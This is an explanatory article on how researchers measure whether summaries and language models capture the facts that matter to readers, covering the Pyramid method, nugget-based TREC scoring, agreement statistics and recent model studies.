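# Measuring whether language models rank facts by importance the way people do

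## What it means to rank facts by importance

In automatic summarization and question answering, a fact's importance is how much it matters to a given reader for a given purpose. Many papers call this *salience*. A summary can contain nothing false and still be inadequate for its reader because it includes minor facts and omits a major one. Since the early 2000s, researchers have measured this problem by weighting each fact according to human judgment and calculating how much of the total weight a text conveys. More recently, they have used the same tools to test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rank facts the way people do.

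A made-up example shows what there is to measure. Suppose a town posts this notice:

> The town will replace the water main under Mill Street from 3 to 7 March. The work will cost $400,000 and is part of a ten-year renewal plan. Cars may not park on the north side of the street that week. Until 10 March, households on the street should boil tap water before drinking it.

Summary A reads: "The town will replace the Mill Street water main from 3 to 7 March, at a cost of $400,000, under a ten-year renewal plan." Summary B reads: "Households on Mill Street, where the town is replacing the water main, should boil tap water before drinking it until 10 March."

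Both summaries are equally accurate, since every statement in them is true to the notice. A has higher coverage, the share of the notice's facts that a summary conveys, because it includes four of the six facts and B includes two. But B would be far more useful to anyone who lives on Mill Street. The table lists the six facts with the importance weights, from 1 to 5, that a resident and a contractor hoping to bid for the next stage might each give them.

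| Fact | In A | In B | Resident | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town will replace the water main | yes | yes | 3 | 3 |
| The work runs from 3 to 7 March | yes | no | 2 | 2 |
| It costs $400,000 | yes | no | 1 | 5 |
| It belongs to a ten-year plan | yes | no | 1 | 5 |
| No parking on the north side | no | no | 3 | 1 |
| Boil tap water until 10 March | no | yes | 5 | 1 |

The resident's weights add up to 15, of which A conveys 7 and B conveys 8. A text's weighted recall is the share of the total weight it covers, which is 47% for A and 53% for B. With the contractor's weights, the figures are 88% and 24%. B's lead under the resident's weights seems too small, though. The choice of scale affects the result, because on a five-point scale the warning about drinking water can count for at most five times as much as the ten-year plan, so a few less important facts nearly make up for its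 absence.

Readers can catch a wrong date by checking it elsewhere, but someone who reads only Summary A has no reason to suspect that it left out the notice's mention of drinking water. Such omissions matter more as people read model-written text instead of sources. The Pew Research Center's *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, 38% of respondents across nine countries had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 (described in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). One in five had seen a bullet-point AI news summary (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through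 to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

Real systems can also be about equally accurate but differ in coverage. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, had 28 models summarize 1,800 conversations. The source supported 96.4% of the facts in summaries by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 96.0% of those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5 covered 81.7% of the key facts and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 70.4%. Both models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by stronger ones. Gemini 3 Pro proposed the key facts, and people decided only on those it later flagged as doubtful, which made up about 6% of the final list.

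A well-written summary does not necessarily select the right facts. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate human summaries against those of five models current in the first half of 2026. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led on coherence.

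### Readers and purposes

The computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones argued that a general-purpose summary is an illusion. *Automatic summarising* (1998) divides a summary's purpose into the situation in which people will use it, its audience, and its use, such as previewing a text, recalling one already read, or replacing one the reader will never open. She held that nobody can evaluate a summary properly without knowing its purpose. Her example was a service that sends public librarians summaries of book reviews, where the real test is whether librarians who see only the summary buy the same books as they would have after reading the review.

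The classic evidence that importance depends on the reader comes from *Taking Different Perspectives on a Story* (Pichert and Anderson, 1976). Pichert and Anderson wrote a story about two boys who skip school and wander around a large house, and divided it into 72 short pieces. They asked one group of students to read it as prospective homebuyers, another as burglars, and a third with no instructions. Each student rated every piece from 1 (easily cut) to 5 (essential). A leaking roof matters to a homebuyer, for example, while a color television matters to a burglar. Kendall's tau between the homebuyers' and burglars' rankings was 0.15, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

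Unreliable ratings do not explain this. When Pichert and Anderson split each group in half at random, the two halves' average ratings correlated at between 0.91 and 0.98. Each average covered about ten people, so individual readers must have agreed less well. The ranking from the group without instructions had a tau of 0.27 with the burglars' and −0.06 with the homebuyers', so it was not midway between them. This is a difficulty for modern tests, which often do not specify a reader. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, told their models only to summarize the conversation above.

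The effect was weaker for a second story, about an island, which one group read as a florist and another as a shipwrecked sailor. The tau rose to 0.53, since flowers and people need many of the same things to survive. Pichert and Anderson also found many details that were trivial from every point of view. So it is reasonable to hope that a test can identify facts no reader needs, but ranking the most important facts requires specifying who the reader is.

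### Content units

One has to separate facts before ranking them by importance. A content unit is one small piece of information that a text either conveys or does not. Each row of the Mill Street table is one content unit. Papers use many names for such units, including idea units, atomic facts, nuggets and subclaims, and the definitions differ in detail.

The main reason for splitting a text into units is to replace a vague question with an easy one. Judges asked "How well does this summary capture what matters?" may each apply their own standards, whereas "Does this summary tell the reader to boil tap water?" mostly has a yes or no answer. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*. They wrote out the units of a human reference summary themselves, then had crowd workers check each machine summary for each unit. The score is the number of units found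 divided by the number written. Agreement among the workers reached about 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, compared with 0.66 and 0.49 in two earlier collections of human judgments. Researchers can also reuse the list of units to check later systems.

Nobody can say exactly how small a unit should be when splitting a text into facts. Liu and Fabbri's team concede that a practical definition of an atomic fact may be impossible. Pichert and Anderson's four raters agreed on 87% of the divisions in the house story and 76% in the island story, and settled the rest by discussion. This matters little for a plain count, as long as every system is scored against the same list. It matters more when the units are weighted. For example, splitting the boil-water warning into "boil tap water" and "until 10 March" and giving each a 5 unintentionally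 doubles the warning's influence on the score.

If a score doesn't weight facts by importance, a long answer can leave out the main point and lose very little. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how many planets the solar system has. An answer that lists the planets but never gives the number eight still scores high, because the number counts as only one claim among many.

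### Where human weights come from

One way to weight facts by importance is to have several people summarize the same text and count how many include each fact. *DiscoTrack* (2025), a set of tests of how well models follow a long text, similarly scores each person, place or thing in a document from 0 to 5 by how many of five summaries mention it. The writers don't have to answer an abstract question about importance, because their choices of what to include show it. But this method requires several summaries of every source, and it gives everything the writers left out the same score of zero, even if they almost included some of it.

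Labeling facts by importance takes less work than counting how many summaries mention them. An assessor reads a question and a list of content units and marks each unit as *vital*, meaning that a good answer must contain it, or *okay*, meaning welcome but not needed. Two grades are coarse, and another assessor may disagree with the labels, so some later researchers pooled several people's labels into finer grades, in effect counting votes instead of summaries.

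The remaining method is to ask people for ratings directly, as Pichert and Anderson did. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) had 18 experts, including physicians and astronomers, rate from 1 to 5 how important it is for a summary to answer a given question, such as what the main intervention in a clinical trial was. Ratings give fine distinctions and cover every unit. But the researchers warn that ratings record what people perceive as important, which may differ from what the same people would put in a summary. For example, someone might rate background as essential but cut it when space runs out.

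### Reading a model's ranking

Research on models also distinguishes between opinion and behavior. Stated importance is the ranking or rating a model gives when asked directly what matters. Observed importance is the ranking researchers infer from what a model includes when space is short. For the Mill Street notice, researchers could ask a model to rate the six facts from 1 to 5, or ask for a ten-word summary and check whether it includes the boil-water warning.

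Trienes and colleagues measured both stated and observed importance. For observed importance, they requested summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words and tracked which questions a reader could still answer from each. This method assumes that a model drops the least important material first as the word limit shrinks. It would fail for a model that ignored the limit or reshuffled which content it included at every length. The team checked for both problems and found that they were largely absent. Stated and observed importance matched only loosely, so a study can't use one as a substitute for the other.

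Researchers can also look inside. As a model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and a small classifier called a probe can learn to predict from them whether a piece of text is important. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, tried this on the written reasoning of five models solving mathematics problems. A step counted as important if the model could not reach the right answer without it. Probes classified at least 80% of steps correctly, where guessing would get 50%. A separate model that read the same reasoning as text got 60% at best. The contest was somewhat uneven, since the probes had training examples and the reader had none, and the labels themselves came from a method that uses the models' internals. (The team repeated the test with other labels to guard against circularity.)

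*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) offers a closer comparison because it probes and questions the same model, Qwen3.8 27B. Its subject is more distant, though, as it covers which words a speaker stresses when reading a sentence aloud. The probe sorted words into three classes with 66.7% accuracy. Direct questioning reached 58.6%, or 62.0% with 500 worked examples, which is no better than giving each word its most common label. The gap between probing and questioning is real but small. Neither study deals with facts in a source text, so it is an extrapolation from this evidence to say that a model's internals hold a better ranking of such facts than its answers do.

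### The statistics

Precision and recall compare a text with a list of what it should contain. Suppose the Mill Street resident needs the three facts rated 3 or higher: the water main, the parking ban and the warning. Summary A has four facts and only one of the three needed, so its precision is 1/4 and its recall is 1/3. Summary B has two facts, both needed, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/3. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which gives 0.29 for A and 0.80 for B.

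Copying the whole notice would raise recall to 1 but lower precision to 1/2, so recall alone is a poor target. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues offer a version of their score that penalizes summaries longer than the human one. In this literature, "precision" can also mean the share of a text's statements that the source supports, and both summaries score 1 in that sense.

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau compare two rankings. Suppose a person ranks four facts as warning, parking, dates, cost, and a model ranks them as dates, warning, parking, cost. For rho, take the difference in rank for each fact (1, 1, 2 and 0), square the differences and add them up to get 6. With *n* facts the formula is

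$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{36}{60} = 0.4$$

Tau is calculated from pairs of facts instead. Four facts make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the order of four pairs and disagree on two, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Both measures run from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, but tau is easier to interpret. If we ignore ties, the tau of 0.15 between the homebuyer and burglar rankings means they put about 57 or 58 of every 100 pairs in the same order, compared with 50 for unrelated rankings.

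For labels, raw agreement flatters the raters, because two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. If two people each call five of ten facts vital and agree on eight of the ten, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If each calls nine of the ten vital and they again agree on eight, chance agreement is 82% and kappa drops to −0.11. Kappa is therefore low for lists on which nearly everything is vital, even when the raters seldom differ.

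Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. In the first of these cases, the observed disagreement is 0.2 and the expected disagreement is about 0.53, so alpha is 0.62, close to kappa. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and on a rating scale it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

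These figures depend on what the raters were asked to judge. The alpha of 0.75 in the 2022 study by Liu, Fabbri and colleagues measures agreement on whether a summary contains a fact. Judging whether a fact is important is harder. When Zhou and colleagues had four experts decide which doubtful facts were key, kappa was 0.60 overall, ranging from 0.45 for customer-service conversations to 0.67 for medical ones. Disagreement about importance sets an agreement ceiling, the highest agreement with human ratings that any model could reach.

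## The Pyramid method for scoring summaries

People who summarize the same text choose different facts, which makes it hard to score a summary by comparing it with a human one. In its early years the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly US government contest for summarization programs, compared each program's output with one person's summary, so a program could lose points for including facts that another person would also have chosen. In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau of Columbia University proposed the Pyramid method, which collects several human summaries and gives each fact more weight the more of them include it.

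In *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007), several people summarize the same article, or the same set of articles, at a fixed length. Annotators then look for information that recurs across the summaries, however it is worded. Each piece of information is a summary content unit (SCU), which can be as short as a date and is never longer than a clause. Its weight is the number of summaries that contain it. For example, six people summarized news reports about industrial espionage in the car industry. All six mentioned that a manager named Lopez had left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that SCU has a weight of 6. Three also gave the month, March 1993, so that SCU has a weight of 3. Annotators split information that appears in only one summary into clauses, each with a weight of 1.

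The SCUs form a pyramid when stacked by weight, with the few that everyone mentioned at the top and the many that only one person mentioned at the bottom. An ideal summary includes SCUs from a lower tier only if it already includes every SCU from the tiers above.

To score a new summary, an annotator marks the SCUs it contains and adds up their weights. Facts outside the pyramid add nothing. The score is this total divided by the highest total that any summary with the same number of SCUs could reach. In symbols, let *n* be the number of human summaries, |*T*ᵢ| the number of SCUs with weight *i*, *D*ᵢ the number of those that the new summary contains, and *X* the number of SCUs in the new summary, including any outside the pyramid. Then

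$$P = \frac{D}{\mathrm{Max}}, \qquad D = \sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,D_i, \qquad \mathrm{Max} = \sum_{i=j+1}^{n} i\,|T_i| + j\left(X - \sum_{i=j+1}^{n} |T_i|\right)$$

where *j* is the lowest weight that the ideal summary has to draw on to reach *X* facts.

Suppose four people's summaries of a text yield 11 SCUs: one of weight 4, two of weight 3, three of weight 2 and five of weight 1. The best possible summary with four SCUs includes the one of weight 4, both of weight 3 and one of weight 2, for a total of 12. A summary whose SCUs have weights 4, 3, 1 and 1 totals 9 and scores 9/12, or 0.75. One with weights 2, 1, 1 and 1 scores 5/12, or 0.42. Both cover 4 of the 11 SCUs, so they would score the same if we only counted SCUs. Any of the three weight-2 SCUs would complete the best summary, so three different summaries can get a perfect score. Nenkova and colleagues consider this a strength, because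 human summaries can differ in content and still seem equally good.

A weakness of the formula is that a summary containing only the weight-4 fact scores 4/4, since no other one-fact summary could do better. A later variant, the modified pyramid score, sets *X* to the average number of SCUs in the human summaries. In the example, the weights add up to 21. Each weight is the number of writers who mention a fact, so the four writers used an average of 21/4 SCUs each, or about 5. The highest possible total with five SCUs is 14, so the modified score divides every summary's total by 14.

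| Weights of the facts in the summary | Share of the 11 facts | Original score | Modified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 1 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| all eleven | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The last row shows a different weakness, which is that the modified score does not penalize length and can in principle exceed 1. Nenkova and colleagues report that it never exceeds 1 in practice, though DUC also asked for summaries of a set length (250 words in 2005). When they tried both versions on that year's contest, the modified score separated the programs better and agreed more closely with assessors' overall ratings. It also saved work, because annotators no longer had to count facts outside the pyramid. Passonneau, McKeown and colleagues used it again the next year in *Applying the Pyramid Method in the 2006 Document Understanding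 Conference*, building each pyramid from four human summaries.

### How many summaries a pyramid needs

A pyramid needs at least about four human summaries to give reliable scores. Nenkova and colleagues took three sets of about ten news articles, gathered ten 100-word summaries of each set, and scored them against pyramids built from one to nine summaries. With only one summary in the pyramid, the same text could score around 0.3 or close to 0.8, depending on who wrote that summary. They treated two summaries as equally good if their scores differed by less than 0.06, about as much as scores change with a different annotator. Judged against the nine-summary pyramid, a one-summary pyramid gave the wrong result for 35% of pairs, a four-summary pyramid for 14%, and a five-summary pyramid for 10%. With four summaries, the worst kind of error, in which the poorer summary scores clearly higher,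 almost never occurred.

For their 2003 paper *Examining the consensus between human summaries*, Hans van Halteren and Simone Teufel collected 50 summaries of one BBC report on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. They divided the summaries into *factoids*, content units much like SCUs. Two pieces of information count as one factoid unless some summary contains one without the other. The 50 summaries contained 256 factoids, although no summary had more than 55. Only three factoids were in all 50 summaries, and together they amount to "Fortuyn was murdered." Only 45 were in at least 30% of the summaries.

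The number of factoids also kept growing as van Halteren and Teufel added summaries, with no sign of leveling off. Part of this growth comes from the definition, because a new summary can require splitting an old factoid in two. A year later, Teufel and van Halteren's *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis* accounted for splitting and added 20 summaries of an article on Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The number of factoids still didn't level off for either text, and splitting and new information seemed to contribute about equally. Some of the new information wasn't in the source. Of the 256 Fortuyn factoids, 87 were missing from the BBC report, because writers had added things they knew or had misread it.

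A pyramid built from four or five summaries omits many facts that another competent writer would include, and a program gets no credit for including them. Most of these facts would have a low weight anyway, which limits the effect on scores.

Teufel and van Halteren concluded that stable rankings need 20 to 30 human summaries. Nenkova and colleagues replied that the two teams were asking different questions. If six programs score 0.69, 0.68, 0.67, 0.66, 0.65 and 0.64 against one pyramid and exactly the reverse against another, the rank correlation is −1, which fails Teufel and van Halteren's test completely. But the scores differ by at most 0.05, so by the 0.06 rule all six programs are equally good both times. Both teams are right about their own question, and five human summaries are enough to tell a clearly better summary from a worse one.

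They are not enough to rank individual facts, which a comparison between models and people requires. Suppose exactly half of all competent writers would include a fact. If four writers choose independently, the fact has a 31% chance of getting a weight of 0 or 1 and the same chance of getting 3 or 4. With 20 writers, the share who include it will fall between 40% and 60% about three times in four. Teufel and van Halteren similarly say that feedback listing the vital facts a program missed in a particular text becomes reliable only with about 20 to 30 summaries, even if the overall ranking of programs settles sooner because errors average out over many texts.

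The annotators are another source of noise. At DUC 2005, pairs of volunteers independently matched the same summaries to six of the pyramids, which had 88 to 171 SCUs each. Nenkova and colleagues measured their agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives partial credit when two people find the same SCU a different number of times. Agreement was middling, from 0.49 to 0.68, but the volunteers were untrained and short of time. The scores were more consistent than the individual decisions. Scores from paired annotators had correlations of 0.76 to 0.95 and differed by about 0.06 on average.

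Teufel and van Halteren worked from ten pages of guidelines and agreed with each other much more, with kappas of 0.86 and 0.87 for marking which factoids a summary contains. Nenkova and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a different way of counting decisions. Teufel and van Halteren agreed less when drawing up the list of factoids, with a kappa of 0.70.

### Cheaper successors

Few researchers could afford all this, and the methods that replaced the Pyramid dropped its weights, mostly to save money. The first was LitePyramid, which Shapira, Gabay and colleagues designed for paid online workers (*Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, 2019). Two workers read each human summary, and each wrote eight short statements of fact. After removing duplicates within each summary, the team had about 51 statements per topic from four summaries and drew 32 at random. Five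 other workers then judged whether a program's summary conveyed each statement, and the score was the share of the statements that a majority found. Testing a program on 20 topics cost $108.

This procedure implicitly gives more weight to facts that more people mentioned, even though nobody merges matching statements from different summaries or counts how often a fact recurs. A fact that four people mentioned can enter the pool four times, so it is more likely to be drawn, perhaps more than once. In the invented example, the pool would hold 21 statements. On average, the summary with weights 4, 3, 1 and 1 would match 9/21 of a random draw and the other summary would match 5/21, which are exactly their weighted recall scores.

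Shapira and colleagues compared LitePyramid scores with the original expert scores for the programs in DUC 2005 and 2006. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, which measures how close they come to a straight-line relation, was 0.81 for 2005 and 0.74 for 2006. Spearman's rho for the rankings was 0.79 and 0.69. The order of the programs therefore changed, but less than when experts rated each summary as a whole, which gave a rho of 0.77 and 0.40. We can't attribute the difference between LitePyramid and the original scores to the missing weights alone, because LitePyramid also replaced experts with crowd workers and used a sample of 32 SCUs instead of about 105, which missed important information on some topics. Using three workers per decision instead of five lowered the correlation by another 6 to 8 points, so the workers' errors clearly affect the results.

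The weights disappeared when researchers moved to newer collections with one human summary per article. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, wanted to test 25 programs on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, where the only reference for each story is the highlights published with it. They note that both the Pyramid and LitePyramid need several references to show which facts matter more. With one reference, every fact in it has a weight of 1 and everything else has a weight of 0. The atomic content units of Liu and colleagues (2022) work the same way. Liu and colleagues list the missing weights among their limitations and planned to explore them later. *PreSumm* (2025), which tries to predict how well programs will summarize a document before any of them has done so, still uses the unweighted score as its ground truth.

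*QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different problem, the vagueness of what counts as one unit. Workers write questions and answers about each verb in the reference summary. "British firm developed the vaccine" becomes two units, one for who developed something and one for what they developed. A summary that mentions the vaccine's development but not the firm gets half the credit instead of none. Such partial matches occurred for 21% of verbs. The method produces about 17 units per reference, compared with 11 for atomic content units, and agreement on whether a summary contains a unit is about the same (alpha 0.74).

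QAPyramid gives every question-answer pair equal weight, but some facts can still count more than others. Zhang and colleagues found that one piece of information can earn credit several times if it is attached to more than one verb. A fact's weight therefore depends partly on how the reference is worded, regardless of what readers need. QAPyramid and atomic content units ranked the five programs that had both scores in nearly the same order, with one pair out of ten swapped (Kendall's tau of 0.8). Since neither score uses importance weights, this agreement doesn't help in judging what effect those weights had.

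A clean test would score the same summaries against the same SCUs twice, with the weights and without them. Collections with a single reference can't be used for this, because they have no weights to remove. Still, over hundreds of articles by different writers, an unweighted score should rank programs roughly as a weighted one does, because a popular fact is more likely to appear in whichever reference is available. If one of the four human summaries in the invented example is picked at random to be the only reference, the summary with weights 4, 3, 1 and 1 will share 9/4 = 2.25 facts with it on average, and the one with weights 2, 1, 1 and 1 will share 1.25. On a single article, an unweighted score depends heavily on which reference is used. When Teufel and van Halteren ranked summaries of one text against one human summary and then against another, the two rankings had an average rho of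 only 0.20 for the Fortuyn report and 0.48 for the Kuwait article.

Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, found a similar split for the units themselves. They had a model check summaries for human-written SCUs, then replaced the SCUs with much coarser units, the reference's whole sentences. When the task was to compare programs, correlation with human Pyramid scores hardly changed, staying at 0.93 or above on all three collections they tested. When the task was to compare individual summaries of the same short article, it fell from 0.70 to 0.37 on the collection with the shortest references. A method can therefore rank programs well while getting a lot wrong about particular facts.

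A score based on one reference also depends on one person's taste. Liu and colleagues had workers rate 12 programs from 1 to 5 on how well their summaries covered the article, without showing them the reference. The programs' average ratings had almost no relation to their scores on atomic content units (a correlation of −0.09, after adjusting the scores for length). In a smaller comparison of four models, OpenAI's GPT-3 had the highest ratings and the lowest unit score, and the human references got lower ratings than any of the models. The workers seem to have been rewarding long, pleasant summaries. Their ratings were closely correlated (0.93) with those of workers who hadn't seen the article, and both sets of ratings rose steeply with length. It's therefore hard to tell from the ratings whether the references chose the facts that mattered.

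### Does frequency measure importance?

The Pyramid method assumes that a fact matters more if more writers mention it. Others have since used this idea for "nugget pyramids" in question answering, which count assessors' votes, and for scoring a document's clauses by how many of five summaries mention them. Nenkova and colleagues say the idea holds only if the writers are equally capable and good at summarizing. The writers' skill does make some difference. Of the 50 people who summarized the Fortuyn report, ten were researchers with native or near-native English and the rest were Dutch students. Van Halteren and Teufel repeatedly drew pairs of samples from ten people's summaries, built a consensus summary from each sample, and used each consensus to rank all the summaries. The two rankings had an average rho of 0.74 when the ten were the researchers and between 0.55 and 0.63 when they were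 students.

One argument for ranking facts by how many summaries include them is that a word limit forces writers to choose between facts, while rating facts does not. The resulting order also looks sensible. The factoids in at least 90% of the Fortuyn summaries amount to "Fortuyn, a politician, was shot dead." Lowering the threshold to 75% adds that he was Dutch and right-wing, that an election was coming, that he had received threats and that there had been an arrest.

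Pyramid scores also correlate with human ratings, but this is poor evidence that the weights are right, because a score that doesn't weigh facts correlates about as well. At DUC 2005, the programs' modified pyramid scores correlated at 0.81 and 0.90 with the overall ratings of two government assessors, who correlated with each other at only 0.83. ROUGE-2, an automatic score that counts the word pairs a summary shares with human-written summaries, correlated with the same assessors at 0.92 and 0.88.

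One objection is that writers share habits, such as naming the person, giving the place and date, and supplying whatever background a sentence needs to make sense, whether or not a reader would miss it. Adding more writers evens out individual quirks but not shared habits. A related effect appears in the factoid data, where 26 summaries mention that Fortuyn spoke out on immigration, 23 that he was against it, and 9 that he wanted to close the borders. Each of these statements implies the one before it, so the vaguest is bound to have the highest count, even if the most specific is the one worth knowing. Van Halteren and Teufel recognized this problem and wanted weights that also reflect how much information a factoid carries. In defense of frequency, background is often useful, since a reader who doesn't know who Fortuyn was can't make much of his death. That seems fair for a summary meant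 to stand on its own, but it is less convincing for a list of what a particular reader needs.

The effect of a fact's position in the source is harder to rule out, because news reports usually open with the main facts and writers may choose those facts just because they come first. Teufel and van Halteren found that giving extra weight to facts mentioned early in the summaries changed the rankings only slightly, but this doesn't show whether the order of the source influenced the writers' choices. This may be less of a problem for news. Journalists put a fact first because they think it important, so position and importance should go together. DUC's writers also worked from sets of articles, in which a fact may open one report and appear in the middle of the next. These points don't apply to a contract or a set of medical notes, where the crucial line can be anywhere. The direct test would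 be to give different writers the same material in different orders and see whether the weights change.

For real readers, the most important objection is that the method gives little weight to facts that only a few people need. If nine residents and one contractor each summarize the Mill Street notice, the cost of the work might get a weight of 1 out of 10, although it is the main thing the contractor wants to know. The weight doesn't show whether a fact is vital to a minority or just one writer's whim. Teufel and van Halteren noticed that some of the human summaries with very low scores took an unusual angle on the story. In the Fortuyn data, van Halteren and Teufel also looked for groups of like-minded writers, which would have suggested distinct needs, and found only a few small clusters. But all the writers were told to write a general summary, and most were students in the same country,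 so the study was unlikely to find such groups.

The usual solution is to build a separate pyramid for each kind of reader. DUC 2005 partly did this by giving writers a specific request. For the espionage case, they had to cover the charges, the people, the government's involvement and the effects on the car industry. Pichert and Anderson's homebuyers and burglars would have produced two different pyramids from one story. Separate pyramids work if researchers know the groups of readers in advance, but each additional group requires at least four or five more summaries.

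Separate pyramids still don't measure how badly a reader needs a fact. If all four residents who summarize the notice mention both the new water main and the warning to boil water, both facts get the maximum weight of 4. But a resident who misses the warning may fall ill, while missing the news about the main does little harm. Adding more writers would not separate the two facts if all of them mention both. A much tighter word limit might, because a resident with room for only one fact would have to choose. Asking the residents what would happen if they didn't know each fact might also work.

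## Vital and okay facts in the TREC question-answering tests

The Pyramid method infers a fact's importance from the number of writers who include it. Another way is to ask a person directly which facts a good answer must contain. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did this in the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), its yearly contest for search and question-answering programs. The question-answering part began in 1999 with questions that have one short answer, such as how many calories a Big Mac has. In 2003, NIST added 50 definition questions, such as "Who is Vlad the Impaler?" and "What is a golden parachute?" According to NIST's *TREC 2003 QA Data*, these came from search logs that Microsoft and AOL donated.

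Many different answers to such a question can be good, so the organizers specified a reader. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* describes the assumed reader as an adult native speaker of English and an "average" reader of US newspapers who had come across an unfamiliar term. NIST's assessors stood in for this reader. This gave them more guidance than "summarize this text," but they still had to decide whether an average reader would rather know how large an organization is or how it makes its money.

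### Nuggets and the F-measure

Ellen Voorhees of NIST first tried the scoring method on eight systems' answers to 25 questions and described it in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003). An assessor read all the systems' answers to a question, along with a definition by the question's author, and listed the relevant facts, or *nuggets*. Each nugget had to be a fact for which the assessor could decide, yes or no, whether an answer contained it. The assessor then marked as *vital* the nuggets that a good definition must include. Later papers call the rest *okay*. Finally, the assessor marked which nuggets each answer contained, regardless of wording.

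For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the assessor listed six nuggets. The vital ones were his acting, his accident and his treatment. The okay ones were his activism on spinal cord injuries, his autobiography and his activism on human embryo research. One system's answer covered his acting, his accident and his activism on spinal cord injuries, so it had two of the three vital nuggets and one okay nugget.

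Recall is easy to calculate from these marks, but precision is not, because it requires counting every fact in an answer, including the irrelevant ones, which assessors found unworkable. Voorhees gives the example of a passage saying that Reeve "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake" of *Rear Window*, which could be split into almost any number of facts. She therefore used length instead. Each nugget in an answer, vital or okay, adds 100 non-space characters to the answer's allowance, and precision falls once the answer exceeds that allowance.

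Let *r* be the number of vital nuggets in the answer, *R* the number of vital nuggets on the list, *a* the number of okay nuggets in the answer, and *l* the answer's length. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{r}{R}, \qquad \text{precision} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{100\,(r+a)}{l}\right), \qquad F_\beta = \frac{(\beta^2+1)\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

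The number β sets how much more recall matters than precision. Voorhees used 5 in the trial and called the value arbitrary. *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) gives β as 5 for the 2003 contest and 3 for 2004 and 2005. It was still 3 in 2006, according to Dang, Lin and Kelly's *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track*.

Suppose an answer of 500 characters contains two of the three vital nuggets and two okay ones. Its recall is 2/3. Its allowance is 400 characters, so its precision is 400/500, or 0.80. With β = 3, F is (10 × 0.80 × 0.67)/(9 × 0.80 + 0.67), or about 0.68. The table compares this answer with three others.

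| Nuggets in the answer | Length | Recall | Precision | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 vital, 2 okay | 500 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 vital, 2 okay | 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 1 vital, 3 okay | 500 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 0 vital, 4 okay | 500 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

Doubling the length lowers the score by only 0.05, while replacing one vital nugget with an okay one cuts it nearly in half. Okay nuggets never raise recall and only offset the penalty for the space they take up. Voorhees intended that a system neither gain nor lose by including them. The score therefore depends almost entirely on which facts the assessor called vital.

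### One assessor's labels

In Voorhees's trial, two assessors judged every question separately, each with their own list of nuggets. The second assessor's scores were higher for all eight systems, by between 0.035 and 0.109. But the two rankings were the same (tau = 0.93) except for one pair of systems, whose scores were nearly tied under both assessors.

This is a mild test because the systems were very different. One system's answers averaged 34 characters and another's averaged 1,237. Changing β had more effect than changing the assessor. A terse system that came fourth with β = 5 came first when Voorhees gave precision more weight.

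A worse problem emerged in the full contests because an answer with no vital nuggets has zero recall, and therefore an F-score of zero, however many okay nuggets it contains. In 2005, for example, the list for the F-16 fighter plane had only one vital nugget, that the first F-16s were built in 1974. An answer that omitted this date scored zero even if it covered everything else on the list. About a quarter of the questions in each year from 2003 to 2005 had only one or two vital nuggets.

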